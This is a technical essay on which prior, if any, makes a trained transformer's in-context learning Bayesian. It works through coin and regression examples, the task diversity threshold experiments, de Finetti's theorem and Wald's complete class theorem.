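# Which prior a trained transformer is Bayesian with respect to

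## What does it mean to say that a transformer is Bayesian with respect to a prior?

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence and outputs a probability for each possible next item. The items can be fragments of words, as in a language model, or numbers, or the results of coin tosses. During pretraining, an optimiser runs through a very large number of sequences and adjusts the network's weights so that the probabilities fit what comes next. The weights then stay fixed, but the transformer often predicts better when its prompt contains more examples. Researchers call this improvement in-context learning.

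A common explanation of in-context learning is that the transformer performs Bayesian inference. It starts with a prior, which is an expectation about which tasks are likely, and the examples in the prompt shift that expectation towards the task at hand. Nobody explicitly gives a language model a prior, so anyone who offers this explanation needs to specify which prior they mean.

### A coin and two priors

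Suppose each training sequence records the tosses of one coin, and the coins differ in their bias, the probability of heads. The bias is the latent task, the quantity that generates a sequence but does not appear in it.

A Bayesian forecaster of the next toss needs two assumptions. The prior gives the probability of each bias before any toss. The likelihood is the assumed probability of the observed examples given a latent task; if tosses are independent, a coin of bias *b* yields three heads and a tail, in some particular order, with probability *b*³(1 − *b*). Multiplying prior by likelihood, and rescaling so that everything adds up to one, gives the posterior, the probability of each bias after the tosses. The posterior predictive distribution is then the forecast of the next item obtained by averaging over tasks with those weights. For a prompt *c*, a task *θ* and a next item *y*:

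$$p(y \mid c) = \sum_{\theta} p(y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid c), \qquad p(\theta \mid c) \propto p(c \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

(With a continuous range of tasks the sum becomes an integral.)

Suppose a coin lands heads in 3 of 4 tosses. Under a uniform prior, which treats every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the forecast for heads on the next toss is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 0.67. This formula, Laplace's rule of succession, is equivalent to adding one head and one tail to the observed counts. A different prior puts half its weight on a bias of 0.25 and half on 0.75. The likelihoods under these biases are 0.0117 and 0.1055, a ratio of one to nine, so the posterior weights are 0.1 and 0.9. The forecast is then 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.70.

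The two forecasts are close here, and on some other prompts they are closer still. On a few they are far apart:

| Tosses seen | Forecast of heads, uniform prior | Forecast of heads, half on 0.25 and half on 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 heads in 4 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 30 heads in 40 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 21 heads in 40 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

In the last row, the predictions after 3 heads out of 4 and 21 out of 40 are the same because the prior allows only two biases. Each head triples the odds on the 0.75 coin and each tail divides them by three, so only the surplus of heads over tails matters, and it is two in both cases.

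A transformer is Bayesian with respect to a prior if its outputs agree with the posterior predictive distribution for that prior, under a stated likelihood and over some range of prompts. The network does not have to store the prior or multiply it by a likelihood. In *Bayes-filtered transformers*, Wei (2025) uses the term Bayes-filtered transformer for a model trained on sequences made by first drawing a task and then drawing data from it. Wei calls such a model "Bayesian by construction" in the ideal case, although it never explicitly represents a posterior.

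Bayesian predictions depend on the likelihood as well as the prior, though the phrase "with respect to a prior" mentions only the prior. In linear regression with a Gaussian prior on the regression vector, the Bayesian predictor pulls its estimates towards zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this pull is stronger when the data are noisier and weaker when the prior is wider. Doubling both the noise variance and the prior variance leaves the point predictions unchanged, so one cannot infer the prior's width from those predictions without knowing the noise level.

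### Why the best predictor on a mixture of tasks is Bayesian

If half of a million training sequences come from coins with a 0.25 probability of heads and half from coins with a 0.75 probability, about 5,900 sequences in the first half and 52,700 in the second will open with heads, heads, tails, heads. Across all the sequences with this opening, the fifth toss is heads in 70 per cent. A network that matches its output to the frequencies in its data will therefore output the Bayesian forecast of 0.70 after this opening, without using anything that looks like Bayes' rule.

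The general argument is short. Write *p*(*y* | *c*) for the frequency with which *y* follows the context *c* across the whole training mixture, and *q*(*y* | *c*) for the network's output. Log loss charges the network −log *q* for whichever item turns up. After the context *c* the expected charge is

$$-\sum_y p(y \mid c)\log q(y \mid c) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The first term is the entropy of the next item, which the network cannot change. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. The best possible output is therefore *p*(*y* | *c*). Because the mixture came from drawing a task and then drawing data from that task, *p*(*y* | *c*) is the posterior predictive distribution, with the training mixture as its prior. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) gives essentially this proof.

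Regression experiments usually train on squared error, where the network outputs a single number *m*. The expected loss after *c* is then the variance of *y* given *c*, plus the squared distance between *m* and the mean of *y* given *c*. Only the second term depends on the network, so the best output is the mean of the posterior predictive distribution. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) calls this second term the Bayes Gap and proves an upper bound on it for a simplified transformer that attends equally to every example. The bound falls as the pretraining prompts become longer and more numerous, down to an error set by the size of the network.

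### What the argument does not settle

All of this describes a predictor that has reached the minimum loss. According to *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026), that requires sufficient capacity, infinite data and perfect optimisation. No trained network meets all these conditions, and this matters because average loss is fairly insensitive to differences between priors.

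If the network trained on coins of bias 0.25 and 0.75 outputs 0.67 after 3 heads in 4 tosses, as though its prior were uniform, its expected loss on the next toss rises by about 0.0025 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms), which is under half a per cent of the ideal predictor's loss. After 21 heads in 40, the same mistake adds 0.064 nats, about 25 times as much, but only about one training sequence in 1,600 has 21 heads in its first 40 tosses. The prompts that would best separate the two priors rarely occur in training. *Learning Source Structure* (2026), which compares transformers with exact Bayesian predictors on sequences of discrete symbols, likewise concludes that "Bayesian behavior cannot be inferred from good average loss alone," and therefore scores the transformer and the Bayesian predictor on the same prompts.

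The problem is worse for prompts from outside the training mixture. An undated note titled *A Research Question* describes a hypothetical model trained on sequences where the probability of one of two symbols is always 1/3 or 2/3, and then shown a long sequence where it is 1/2. An exact Bayesian with the training prior considers only 1/3 and 2/3 possible, so its forecast will be near one of them most of the time, depending on which symbol has appeared more often so far, and rarely near the correct value of 1/2. A trained transformer might do the same, do better, or output nonsense. Its training loss barely distinguishes these cases, because a balanced sequence becomes less probable under the training mixture as it gets longer. *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* (Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that pretraining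 only weakly constrains what a model does on prompts unlike its training data, so Bayesian behaviour there is not guaranteed.

### Two papers from the end of 2021

The Bayesian account of in-context learning goes back to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), in which Xie, Liang and colleagues tried to explain why a language model trained only to continue documents could pick up a task from a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". They proposed that each document has a latent concept that makes it coherent (biographies, say, tend to run from name to nationality to occupation), and that a model has to infer this concept from the text so far to predict the rest well. In their account, the model infers a prompt's concept in the same way, and the examples help because they share a concept.

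Such a prompt is still a strange document, since real biographies do not jump from "German" to another person's name. Xie and colleagues modelled each concept as a hidden Markov model, a generator that moves between unobserved states and emits a token from each. They proved that if each example provides more evidence about the concept than the unnatural joins destroy, the predictor's error approaches the best achievable as the number of examples grows. The proof assumes that the language model fits the pretraining distribution exactly, so the theorem is about the ideal minimiser.

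They also trained real networks on about 10 million tokens generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt, but stayed flat when the training data contained a single concept. In-context learning failed when the data contained every possible token transition but no concept structure. It also failed on prompts from five new concepts outside the training family, as expected if the model's prior covers only the five training concepts.

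The training mixture cannot explain one difference between two networks that both learned from it. With the smallest vocabulary, a 12-layer transformer reached a validation loss of 1.33 and an in-context accuracy of 81 per cent, while an LSTM, an older recurrent design, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but an accuracy of 96 per cent.

A month later Müller and colleagues published the same mathematics as a practical method. Exact Bayesian prediction usually takes too much computation, so they trained a transformer to approximate it. Their method can use any prior that a computer can sample from. They drew many artificial datasets from the prior, hid some of the answers, and trained the transformer to predict them. The trained model, called a prior-data fitted network, takes in a new dataset and outputs an approximate posterior predictive distribution in a single pass. They tested it on Gaussian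 processes with fixed settings, a family of priors over functions for which the exact answer is available, and the network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. The approach later developed into TabPFN, a model for small tables of data that Aswadi and colleagues describe as the current state of the art.

Xie and colleagues use the prior to explain a behaviour that people had already observed. Müller and colleagues instead specify the prior before training and use it as an input, so if the network's forecasts don't match the posterior predictive distribution, the network has clearly failed.

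### Three things that people call "the prior"

Each dataset used to train a prior-data fitted network comes from a newly drawn task. Much of the research on in-context learning instead uses a finite list of tasks, which makes the word "prior" ambiguous. Suppose a mint makes coins with biases spread uniformly between 0 and 1. An experimenter takes two of them, which happen to have biases 0.25 and 0.75, and trains a transformer only on tosses of those two coins.

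The task-list prior puts equal probability on each of the M tasks used in training and none on any other. Here M is 2, and the forecast after 3 heads in 4 flips is 0.70. The optimality argument above uses this prior because the training mixture contains only the two coins. The task-generating prior is the continuous distribution from which the M training tasks were drawn. Here it is the mint's uniform distribution, which gives a forecast of 0.67 after the same flips. The network is trained only on the two coins drawn from this distribution. The implicit prior is the one implied by the trained model's outputs. It might match either of the other priors or neither, and it might not exist.

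*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses "memorising predictor" for the Bayesian predictor with the task-list prior and "generalising predictor" for the one with the task-generating prior. The paper also asks why a network would ever learn to generalise, given that memorising almost always gives a lower training loss.

Networks sometimes depart from the Bayesian predictions for the list of tasks they were pretrained on. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, call such a network "non-Bayesian with respect to the pretraining task distribution". Wurgaft and colleagues class the same kind of behaviour as Bayesian with a different prior. The two descriptions are consistent because they refer to different priors. But if a network counts as Bayesian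 both when it follows the task list and when it departs from it, this raises the question of what behaviour would not count as Bayesian.

If theorists may choose the prior after seeing the behaviour, perhaps no behaviour could count against the Bayesian account. In the coin example, suppose the network outputs 0.68 after 3 heads in 4, which matches neither forecast. A beta prior with both parameters near 0.78, which puts slightly more weight on the extremes, gives 0.68. For any single forecast, there is a prior that produces it. Many forecasts at once are harder to fit, because one prior has to produce them all. De Finetti's theorem on sequences whose order does not matter gives conditions under which such a prior exists. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024) build on that theorem in *Pre-training and in-context learning IS Bayesian inference a la De Finetti*, and call their own observation "tautological".

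Psychologists had this argument about people a decade earlier. In *Bayesian just-so stories in psychology and neuroscience*, Bowers and Davis (2012) complained that modellers could alter priors, likelihoods and utility functions in many arbitrary ways to suit the data, "making the models unfalsifiable". Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed how researchers use such models and had not tested the framework against specific alternatives. In a rejoinder, Bowers and Davis added that a successful Bayesian model is weak evidence for its prior, since a different prior and likelihood would quite likely fit as well.

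The dispute should be easier to settle for small transformers than for people, because nobody can look up the distribution of experiences that shaped a person's expectations. An experimenter who trains a transformer on M coins has the list of coins and knows the mint they came from, so they can write down both candidate priors before giving the transformer its first prompt.

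## What do transformers trained on a finite list of regression tasks do?

Raventós and colleagues ran the regression version of the coin experiment in 2023. The latent task is a regression vector *w* of eight numbers. Each example in the prompt pairs an input *x*, also eight numbers, with an output *y*, which is the sum of the entries of *x*, weighted by the entries of *w*, plus noise. The transformer isn't given *w* and has to predict *y* for a new *x* from the examples.

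Raventós and colleagues drew M vectors *w* once from a standard Gaussian, so each entry came independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They trained the network on those vectors alone, with M running up to 2²⁰, about a million. For each training sequence they picked one of the M vectors at random and generated 16 pairs with fresh inputs and fresh noise of variance 0.25, so tasks recur during training but each sequence is new. The network predicts each of the 16 outputs from the earlier pairs and the current input, and training minimises the average squared error.

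Their main model has eight layers and the same design as GPT-2. They trained it for 500,000 steps of 256 sequences each, or 128 million sequences in all. That is two million sequences per task when M is 64, and about 3,900 when M is 32,768.

### The two formulas

Regression is a convenient test because both candidate priors give predictors with exact formulas. Each predictor estimates *w* from the examples so far and applies that estimate to the new input.

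For the task-list prior, the estimate before the *k*th output is a weighted average of the M training vectors:

$$\hat{w}_k^{\text{mem}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} a_i\, w^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} a_i}, \qquad a_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\left(y_j - w^{(i)\top}x_j\right)^2\right)$$

This is the memorising predictor, called dMMSE (discrete minimum mean squared error) in the regression papers. The weight *a* is the likelihood of the examples under a given training vector, omitting constants that cancel. With σ² = 0.25, a vector that misses one output by 1 gets about 14 per cent of the weight it would have had with a perfect fit. Before any examples, the weights are equal, so the estimate is the average of the training vectors.

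For the task-generating prior, the sum becomes an integral over all possible vectors. The posterior density of *w* is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert y - Xw\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2\right)$$

where *X* stacks the inputs seen so far as rows and *y* stacks their outputs. This density is Gaussian, so its mean lies at its peak. Setting the gradient to zero gives

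$$\hat{w}_k^{\text{gen}} = \left(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1} X^\top y$$

This is ridge regression. Without the term σ²*I* it would be ordinary least squares, which has no unique solution when there are fewer than eight examples. The extra term pulls the estimate towards zero, and its size is the noise variance divided by the prior variance of 1. The M training vectors do not appear in the formula.

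Suppose the task is one-dimensional and the list contains only 0.5 and 2, but a prompt comes from an unlisted task, *w* = 1. For simplicity, let every input be 1 and every output exactly 1. After one example, ridge estimates 0.80 and the memorising predictor 0.77. After ten, ridge estimates 0.98, while the memorising predictor has settled on 0.50, the closest task on its list, and further examples only increase the weight it gives to that wrong task.

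### Where the model leaves the task list

When the list had up to about 64 (2⁶) tasks, the trained model's error on them was almost as low as the memorising predictor's, which is the lowest possible. On new tasks drawn from the Gaussian, the model did much worse than ridge regression. We would expect both results from the minimum-loss argument.

Above 64 tasks, the model's predictions began to differ from those of the memorising predictor. Its errors were smaller on new tasks and larger on the listed tasks. Only the listed tasks count towards the training loss, so the model's training loss was higher than the minimum possible.

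Undertraining could explain this, because a longer list means fewer sequences per task. To check, Raventós and colleagues kept M fixed and raised the number of sequences per step from 256 to 512 and then to 1,024. If the network was undertrained, its predictions should have moved towards the memorising predictor. They did for lists of up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks. Somewhere between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks the effect reversed, and more sequences from the same list moved the predictions closer to ridge, on both listed and new tasks.

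Raventós and colleagues call M the task diversity and this point of reversal the task diversity threshold. They found the same threshold when they doubled the number of training steps instead. Training on the same total number of sequences gave the same result with batches of 128, 256 or 512.

| Tasks in the list (main model) | Predictions after standard training | Effect of more sequences per task |
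|---|---|---|
| Up to about 2⁶ | Match the memorising predictor | Towards the memorising predictor |
| About 2⁶ to 2¹⁴ | Between the two predictors | Towards the memorising predictor |
| 2¹⁵ and above | Close to ridge | Towards ridge |

In the middle row, a model trained on 1,000 tasks already does better on new tasks than its training data would justify, but it loses some of this advantage with more training. Undertraining could reasonably explain this result, but it doesn't explain the last row well.

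The memorising predictor and ridge still differ by then. As M grows, the list fills out the Gaussian and the memorising predictor approaches ridge. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, note that ridge is therefore nearly optimal for a very long list, although specialising to the listed tasks still lowers the expected loss at every finite M. But in eight dimensions, even with 32,768 random tasks, a typical new task lies roughly 0.9 away from the nearest listed one, while task vectors have a typical length of 2.8. At that list length, Raventós and colleagues found the memorising predictor far worse than ridge on new tasks, while the transformer was about as good as ridge.

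They repeated the experiment with a smaller, four-layer model and found a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Training it on eight times as much data did not move the threshold, although Wurgaft and colleagues dispute that such a model would stay near ridge however long it was trained. Below the threshold, the small model's predictions first approached ridge and then moved back towards the memorising predictor, a pattern now called transient generalisation. For lists of up to 2¹⁰ tasks, the training time before this turn grew roughly in proportion to M^0.47. With longer lists, the model was still approaching ridge when training ended, long after this trend predicts it would turn.

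The weights of the small models support the same conclusion. Raventós and colleagues averaged the weights of a model trained on a finite list with those of a model that received a new Gaussian task for every sequence. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a network that performs badly. But for lists of about 2¹³ tasks or more, the averaged network's training loss was hardly higher than the mean of the two original models' losses, which suggests that both models had found nearly the same solution. For shorter lists, the loss rose sharply.

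In 2025, Carroll and colleagues and Wurgaft and colleagues again found that the task list fits the transformer's predictions better at low M and ridge does at high M. Aswadi and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026, and also saw it in task vectors recovered from the model by sampling. The values of M at which the change occurs depend on the set-up. Carroll and colleagues' two-layer transformer, trained with half the noise variance, matched the memorising predictor up to 128 tasks and ridge from 362.

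### What the controls say about the prior

A model could match ridge on average without having the Gaussian as its implicit prior. For example, its prior might be a blurred version of the task list, with some probability spread around each listed vector. Two of the controls address this possibility.

In one test, Raventós and colleagues gave models tasks along a path from one listed vector to another, rescaling each intermediate vector to the average length of the two ends. Halfway along, the task is far from anything on the list, and the memorising predictor failed there at all three list lengths tested. With 2⁵ tasks on the list, the model followed the memorising predictor along the whole path and did worse than ridge in the middle. With 2¹⁰, it beat the memorising predictor in the middle but did worse than ridge, and with 2¹⁵ it matched ridge there. *When can in-context learning generalize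 out of task distribution?* (2025) describes a similar test without noise in the outputs, where the memorising predictor picks the listed task with the smallest squared error. Transformers did about as well as this predictor when the list was short, and better when it was long.

The other control tests the blurred list directly. It replaces each listed vector with a small Gaussian cloud of variance ε²:

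$$p(w) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathcal{N}\!\left(w;\, w^{(i)},\, \varepsilon^2 I\right)$$

With ε near zero, the blurred prior is the task-list prior, and with a very large ε it is a Gaussian much wider than the true one. Raventós and colleagues searched for the ε that gave the blurred predictor its lowest error on new tasks. Even with that ε, the predictor had a higher error than the transformer from 2¹³ training tasks onwards.

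So the model is doing something better than remembering the list imprecisely, at least if imprecision means equal round clouds centred on the listed tasks. This family of priors does not quite include the task-generating prior, because widening the clouds also makes the whole distribution too wide. The control does not test priors whose centres move towards zero as the clouds widen. Those priors could change smoothly from the blurred list into the standard Gaussian, and one of them might fit the models in the middle row of the table.

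Raventós and colleagues also tested whether transformers have a built-in bias towards ridge regression, whatever distribution the tasks come from. They drew the entries of the task vectors from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, so ridge was no longer the best predictor for new tasks. The threshold again fell between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, and beyond it more training improved performance on new Laplace tasks. They conclude that the model learns the optimal predictor for the Laplace prior, just as it does for the Gaussian.

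This is the most informative control for the choice of prior, because it changes the distribution that the training tasks are drawn from and checks whether the model changes with it. It is weaker than it looks, though, because it only compares the model's error with that of another transformer, trained on an unlimited supply of fresh Laplace tasks, which is treated as the optimum. If all transformers of this kind were biased towards ridge, both networks would share the bias and their errors would still agree. Comparing the model's predictions with ridge and with the exact Laplace posterior mean would settle which prior the model matches.

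The space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a predictor that needed a listed task close to every new one would need an exponentially longer list. Raventós and colleagues trained a larger, 12-layer model in 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, keeping the signal-to-noise ratio constant. The threshold rose only in proportion to the dimension, from about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks. With 2²⁰ tasks, the model stayed close to ridge in every dimension they tried, while the memorising predictor moved further from ridge as the dimension rose.

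The last group of controls changed the network and its training but kept the task distribution the same. Stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights, lowered the threshold but also made the model's predictions above it less like those of ridge regression. Making the small model deeper or wider raised its threshold, while widening the main model had no effect. Raventós and colleagues suspect that only the small model was short of capacity.

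These results show that the training data alone doesn't determine which of the two priors a transformer uses, and that the network matters too. A list of 2¹³ tasks is above the small model's threshold and below the main model's. With more training sequences from such a list, the small model moves towards ridge and the main model moves away from it.

### Whether to call this Bayesian

Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference with the pretraining distribution as the prior cannot fully explain how the model learns new tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the right question about in-context learning is "under what assumptions is it Bayesian". The two descriptions are compatible because they refer to different priors, and Raventós and colleagues themselves describe ridge regression as the Bayesian estimator for a Gaussian prior.

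They differ on why the network ends up with its prior. For the task-list prior, the minimum-loss argument is a real explanation, because it makes a prediction for every number of tasks M without relying on the network's observed behaviour. The prediction holds up to about 64 tasks and fails clearly above the threshold.

The task-generating prior has no comparable support, since the network could lower its training loss by switching from ridge to the memorising predictor. Saying that the network predicts like ridge because its prior is Gaussian only restates the measurement, unless something also explains how training on the list produces a Gaussian prior. Raventós and colleagues suggest "some form of implicit regularization", meaning an unidentified tendency of training to avoid certain solutions, but this does little to explain the result.

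Wurgaft and colleagues offer an explanation that assumes networks are biased towards simple predictors. Ridge is simpler than a predictor that has to store thousands of vectors. In their account, pretraining resembles Bayesian inference with two hypotheses, the memorising predictor and the generalising one, and a prior that favours the simpler one. This simplicity bias explains why the model generalises, and the Gaussian prior over tasks is a result of it. The explanation does much more than relabel the behaviour, but it relies on a different prior, over predictors, which also needs independent support.

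Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, explain the same behaviour without a prior over predictors. They analyse kernel regression, a simpler learning method whose features stay fixed during training, and break the memorising predictor into polynomial terms of increasing degree. The kernel method learns the low-degree terms first. Up to degree three, these terms depend only on the mean and covariance of the listed tasks, and together they approximate ridge. The higher-degree terms, which depend on finer statistics of the list, make the predictor memorise. On this account, a learner passes close to ridge on its way to memorising, and generalising is just "underfitting the memorizing solution".

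This would explain where a Gaussian prior comes from. A Gaussian is fully determined by its mean and covariance, so a network that has learned only the mean and covariance of its tasks will predict roughly as if its prior were Gaussian. A list of 32,768 tasks is enough to estimate both well, because the average of each entry across the list is typically within about 0.006 of zero. The network would not need access to the distribution the tasks were drawn from.

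Turnbull and Simon tested the idea on 12-layer transformers, using three lists of 256 tasks with the same mean and covariance. The lists differed mainly in their fourth cumulant, which measures how far the tails of a distribution depart from a Gaussian's. All three models initially approached ridge. The model trained on ordinary Gaussian draws was the first to start memorising, and the model whose list had its fourth cumulant cut to 0.3 of the original value started later. The model whose list had a fourth cumulant of zero was still generalising at the end of training. Since all three lists were the same length, the number of tasks alone cannot determine whether a model memorises or generalises.

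Turnbull and Simon's theory also has gaps. With 16 examples in eight dimensions, the third-degree terms capture only 64 per cent of the ridge solution, and a transformer above the threshold comes closer to ridge than that. Raventós and colleagues also argue against underfitting, because models above their threshold keep approaching ridge as training continues. However, the theory allows for a very late turn towards memorising, which no finite training run can rule out.

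Tasks drawn from a Laplace prior could help separate the explanations. If the network has learned only the mean and covariance of its tasks, it should predict like ridge regression with a matching covariance, even though the prior is not Gaussian. If it has learned the prior itself, it should predict like the exact optimal predictor for that prior. The Laplace control compares one transformer's errors with another's, so it cannot distinguish these explanations.

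Describing the network's prior as Gaussian is still somewhat informative. The experimenters knew the ridge formula before training, and it had no free parameters once the noise level and the distribution that generated the tasks were fixed. A network that stopped relying on the task list could have learned any other predictor, such as least squares with no penalty or with a penalty ten times too large. The trained network came close to the ridge formula, which is a substantive finding whatever the cause.

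The label is less helpful for the main model between 64 and 16,384 tasks, where the predictions match neither formula. Wurgaft and colleagues describe such models as a weighted average of the two predictors. Training determines the weights, and the prompt does not change them. A Bayesian forecaster whose prior mixed the list and the Gaussian would instead shift weight towards the list when the examples fitted a listed task, and towards the Gaussian when they did not.

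## Is there always some prior that makes a predictor Bayesian?

One could still look for a third prior that fits the networks in the middle range of Raventós and colleagues' experiment. But without limits on what counts as a hypothesis, the search would always succeed, so finding such a prior would not be informative.

### A prior with a single hypothesis

Multiplying a sequence model's next-item probabilities gives the probability of the whole sequence:

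$$q(x_1, \dots, x_n) = q(x_1)\, q(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdots q(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

The model is therefore also a process that could generate data. Ryabko (2019), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, calls predictors and data sources "objects of the same kind". Suppose the prior assigns probability 1 to the model's own process. The posterior then stays at 1 whatever the data, so the posterior predictive distribution equals the model's output on every prompt.

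A model that gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss, 0.3 after a head and 0.7 after a tail appears to show the gambler's fallacy. Under this construction, its predictions are exactly Bayesian, with a prior that puts all its probability on a process in which tosses tend to alternate.

It is also easy to build a prior that the data do update. Let each hypothesis be an infinite sequence of tosses, and spread the prior over these sequences according to the model's own probabilities. Each hypothesis predicts every toss with certainty, so updating eliminates the sequences that disagree with the tosses so far. The posterior changes with every toss, but the forecasts are still exactly the model's, and this description would still fit any model. The same argument applies to regression models that output a single number if we put a Gaussian around that number.

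Economists have run into this problem when testing whether people are Bayesian. Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, point out that a laboratory experiment tests a theory of updating together with an assumption about how the subjects understand the experiment. They show that if that understanding can be anything, standard updating can accommodate any behaviour, including apparent overconfidence. *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) likewise concludes that "Bayesian updating itself is not testable" from a finite set of choices, though the paper's wider model of agents with common beliefs is refutable.

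The claim that a transformer is Bayesian with respect to some prior is therefore empty until we specify which hypotheses the prior may cover and what likelihood goes with each.

### De Finetti's theorem

The usual restriction is that examples are independent given the latent task. For coin tosses, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti found exactly when a prior of this kind exists. An infinite sequence of tosses is exchangeable if and only if there is a prior *μ* over the bias *θ* such that every particular sequence of *n* tosses with *k* heads has probability

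$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^k (1-\theta)^{n-k}\, d\mu(\theta)$$

One direction follows because the formula depends only on the number of heads. For the other, suppose that order does not matter. Given the number of heads in the first *N* tosses, every arrangement is then equally likely, so the tosses are like draws without replacement from an urn of *N* tickets marked "heads" or "tails". When *N* is very large, removing a few tickets hardly changes the share of heads in the urn, so the first few draws behave like independent tosses of a coin whose bias is that share. The prior is the distribution of that share as *N* goes to infinity.

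The condition concerns the probability of whole sequences, and a forecaster can fail it even if each forecast ignores the order of the tosses. Suppose a forecaster considers only coins of bias 0.25 and 0.75. After an even number of tosses, it uses a prior that weights them equally, and after an odd number, one that favours the 0.75 coin by nine to one. Each forecast depends only on the counts of heads and tails. But no single prior over biases produces these forecasts, because they give heads then tails a probability of 0.5 × 0.27, or 0.13, and tails then heads a probability of 0.5 × 0.625, or 0.31.

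The sequence also has to be infinite, or at least extendable without end. Drawing both tickets from an urn that holds one heads ticket and one tails ticket gives heads–tails or tails–heads with probability one half each, so the sequence is exchangeable. But no prior over *θ* can produce these probabilities, because two heads never occur, which requires *θ* to be 0 with certainty, and two tails never occur, which requires it to be 1.

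Later versions of the theorem cover other kinds of items by replacing the bias with an arbitrary distribution over items. In regression, if a model treats its (*x*, *y*) pairs as exchangeable, there is a prior over distributions of pairs, but those distributions need not be linear or have Gaussian noise. Exchangeability makes the pairs independent given the task but doesn't determine the rest of the likelihood. Ye and colleagues' observation that pretraining amounts to Bayesian inference has the same limit. It also assumes exchangeability, which has to be tested experimentally in a trained network.

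### Why good predictors tend to have a prior

The statistician Abraham Wald instead arrived at priors by considering how well rules perform. Given a set of tasks, a likelihood and a loss, a rule's risk on a task is its expected loss when that task generates the data. One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher on any task and lower on at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it.

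By Wald's complete class theorem, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior or a pointwise limit of Bayes rules. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) list the conditions in *Bayes with No Shame*. The sets of tasks, possible outputs and rules, including randomised rules, must all be compact (for sets of numbers, closed and bounded). The set of achievable risks must be closed in a suitable sense, and the loss must be lower semicontinuous, meaning it cannot jump upwards at a limit.

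The coins of bias 0.25 and 0.75 illustrate where the prior comes from. Suppose a forecaster predicts the probability of heads before any toss and is scored by squared error. On a coin of bias *θ*, a forecast *q* adds (*q* − *θ*)² to the unavoidable expected loss from the toss itself. A forecast of 0.8 is inadmissible because 0.75 has a lower expected loss on both coins. A forecast of 0.6 adds 0.1225 on the 0.25 coin and 0.0225 on the 0.75 coin, and any change that reduces one of these losses raises the other. A forecast of 0.6 is also the Bayesian forecast for a prior with weight 0.7 on the 0.75 coin.

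The general proof for finitely many tasks is geometric. Plot each rule as a point whose coordinates are its risks on the various tasks. Randomising between two rules gives any point on the line segment between their points, so the set of points is convex. An admissible rule lies on the lower edge of this set, where a flat surface can touch the set without cutting into it. The direction perpendicular to that surface has no negative coordinates, and rescaling them to add to one gives a prior under which the rule is optimal.

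If nobody could improve a network on some tasks without making it worse on others, it is a Bayes rule or a limit of Bayes rules, however it works internally. Because engineers train networks to predict well, it is unsurprising when a good one looks Bayesian, and we can learn little from the resemblance about how the network works.

The theorem still does not guarantee a prior for every good network. Real networks are at best nearly admissible, and the theorem also allows limits of Bayesian predictors, which need not be Bayesian themselves. For example, ridge regression approaches ordinary least squares as the prior variance grows without bound, but no prior that integrates to one gives least squares exactly.

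Polson and Zantedeschi point out that a rule can be admissible at every length of data but need different priors at different lengths. The forecaster who switches priors between even and odd numbers of tosses is an example. Each prior gives both coins some weight, so every forecast is admissible at its own length, but no single prior fits the whole series.

A predictor can be Bayesian with respect to some prior and still predict badly. One example is a forecaster who starts at 0.5 and then predicts the share of heads so far. These forecasts fit a prior with half its weight on a two-headed coin and half on a two-tailed coin. After one head, the forecast is 1, and it stays there as long as heads keep coming. Once the coin has landed both ways, the data have zero probability under the prior, so Bayes' rule no longer applies and any forecast is compatible with the prior. Polson and Zantedeschi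 show that this frequency rule is inadmissible under log loss. Adding half a head and half a tail to the counts gives a lower expected loss for every bias strictly between 0 and 1, because the frequency rule risks an infinite loss whenever all the tosses so far have been identical.

### Matching any predictor with a mixture

Under log loss, a version of Wald's result holds with almost no conditions. Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, considers an arbitrary set of processes that generate sequences of symbols from a finite alphabet. For any predictor, there is a weighted mixture of countably many processes from the set whose long-run average loss is no higher than the predictor's, whichever process in the set generates the sequence. This mixture is a Bayesian predictor, and its weights are the prior.

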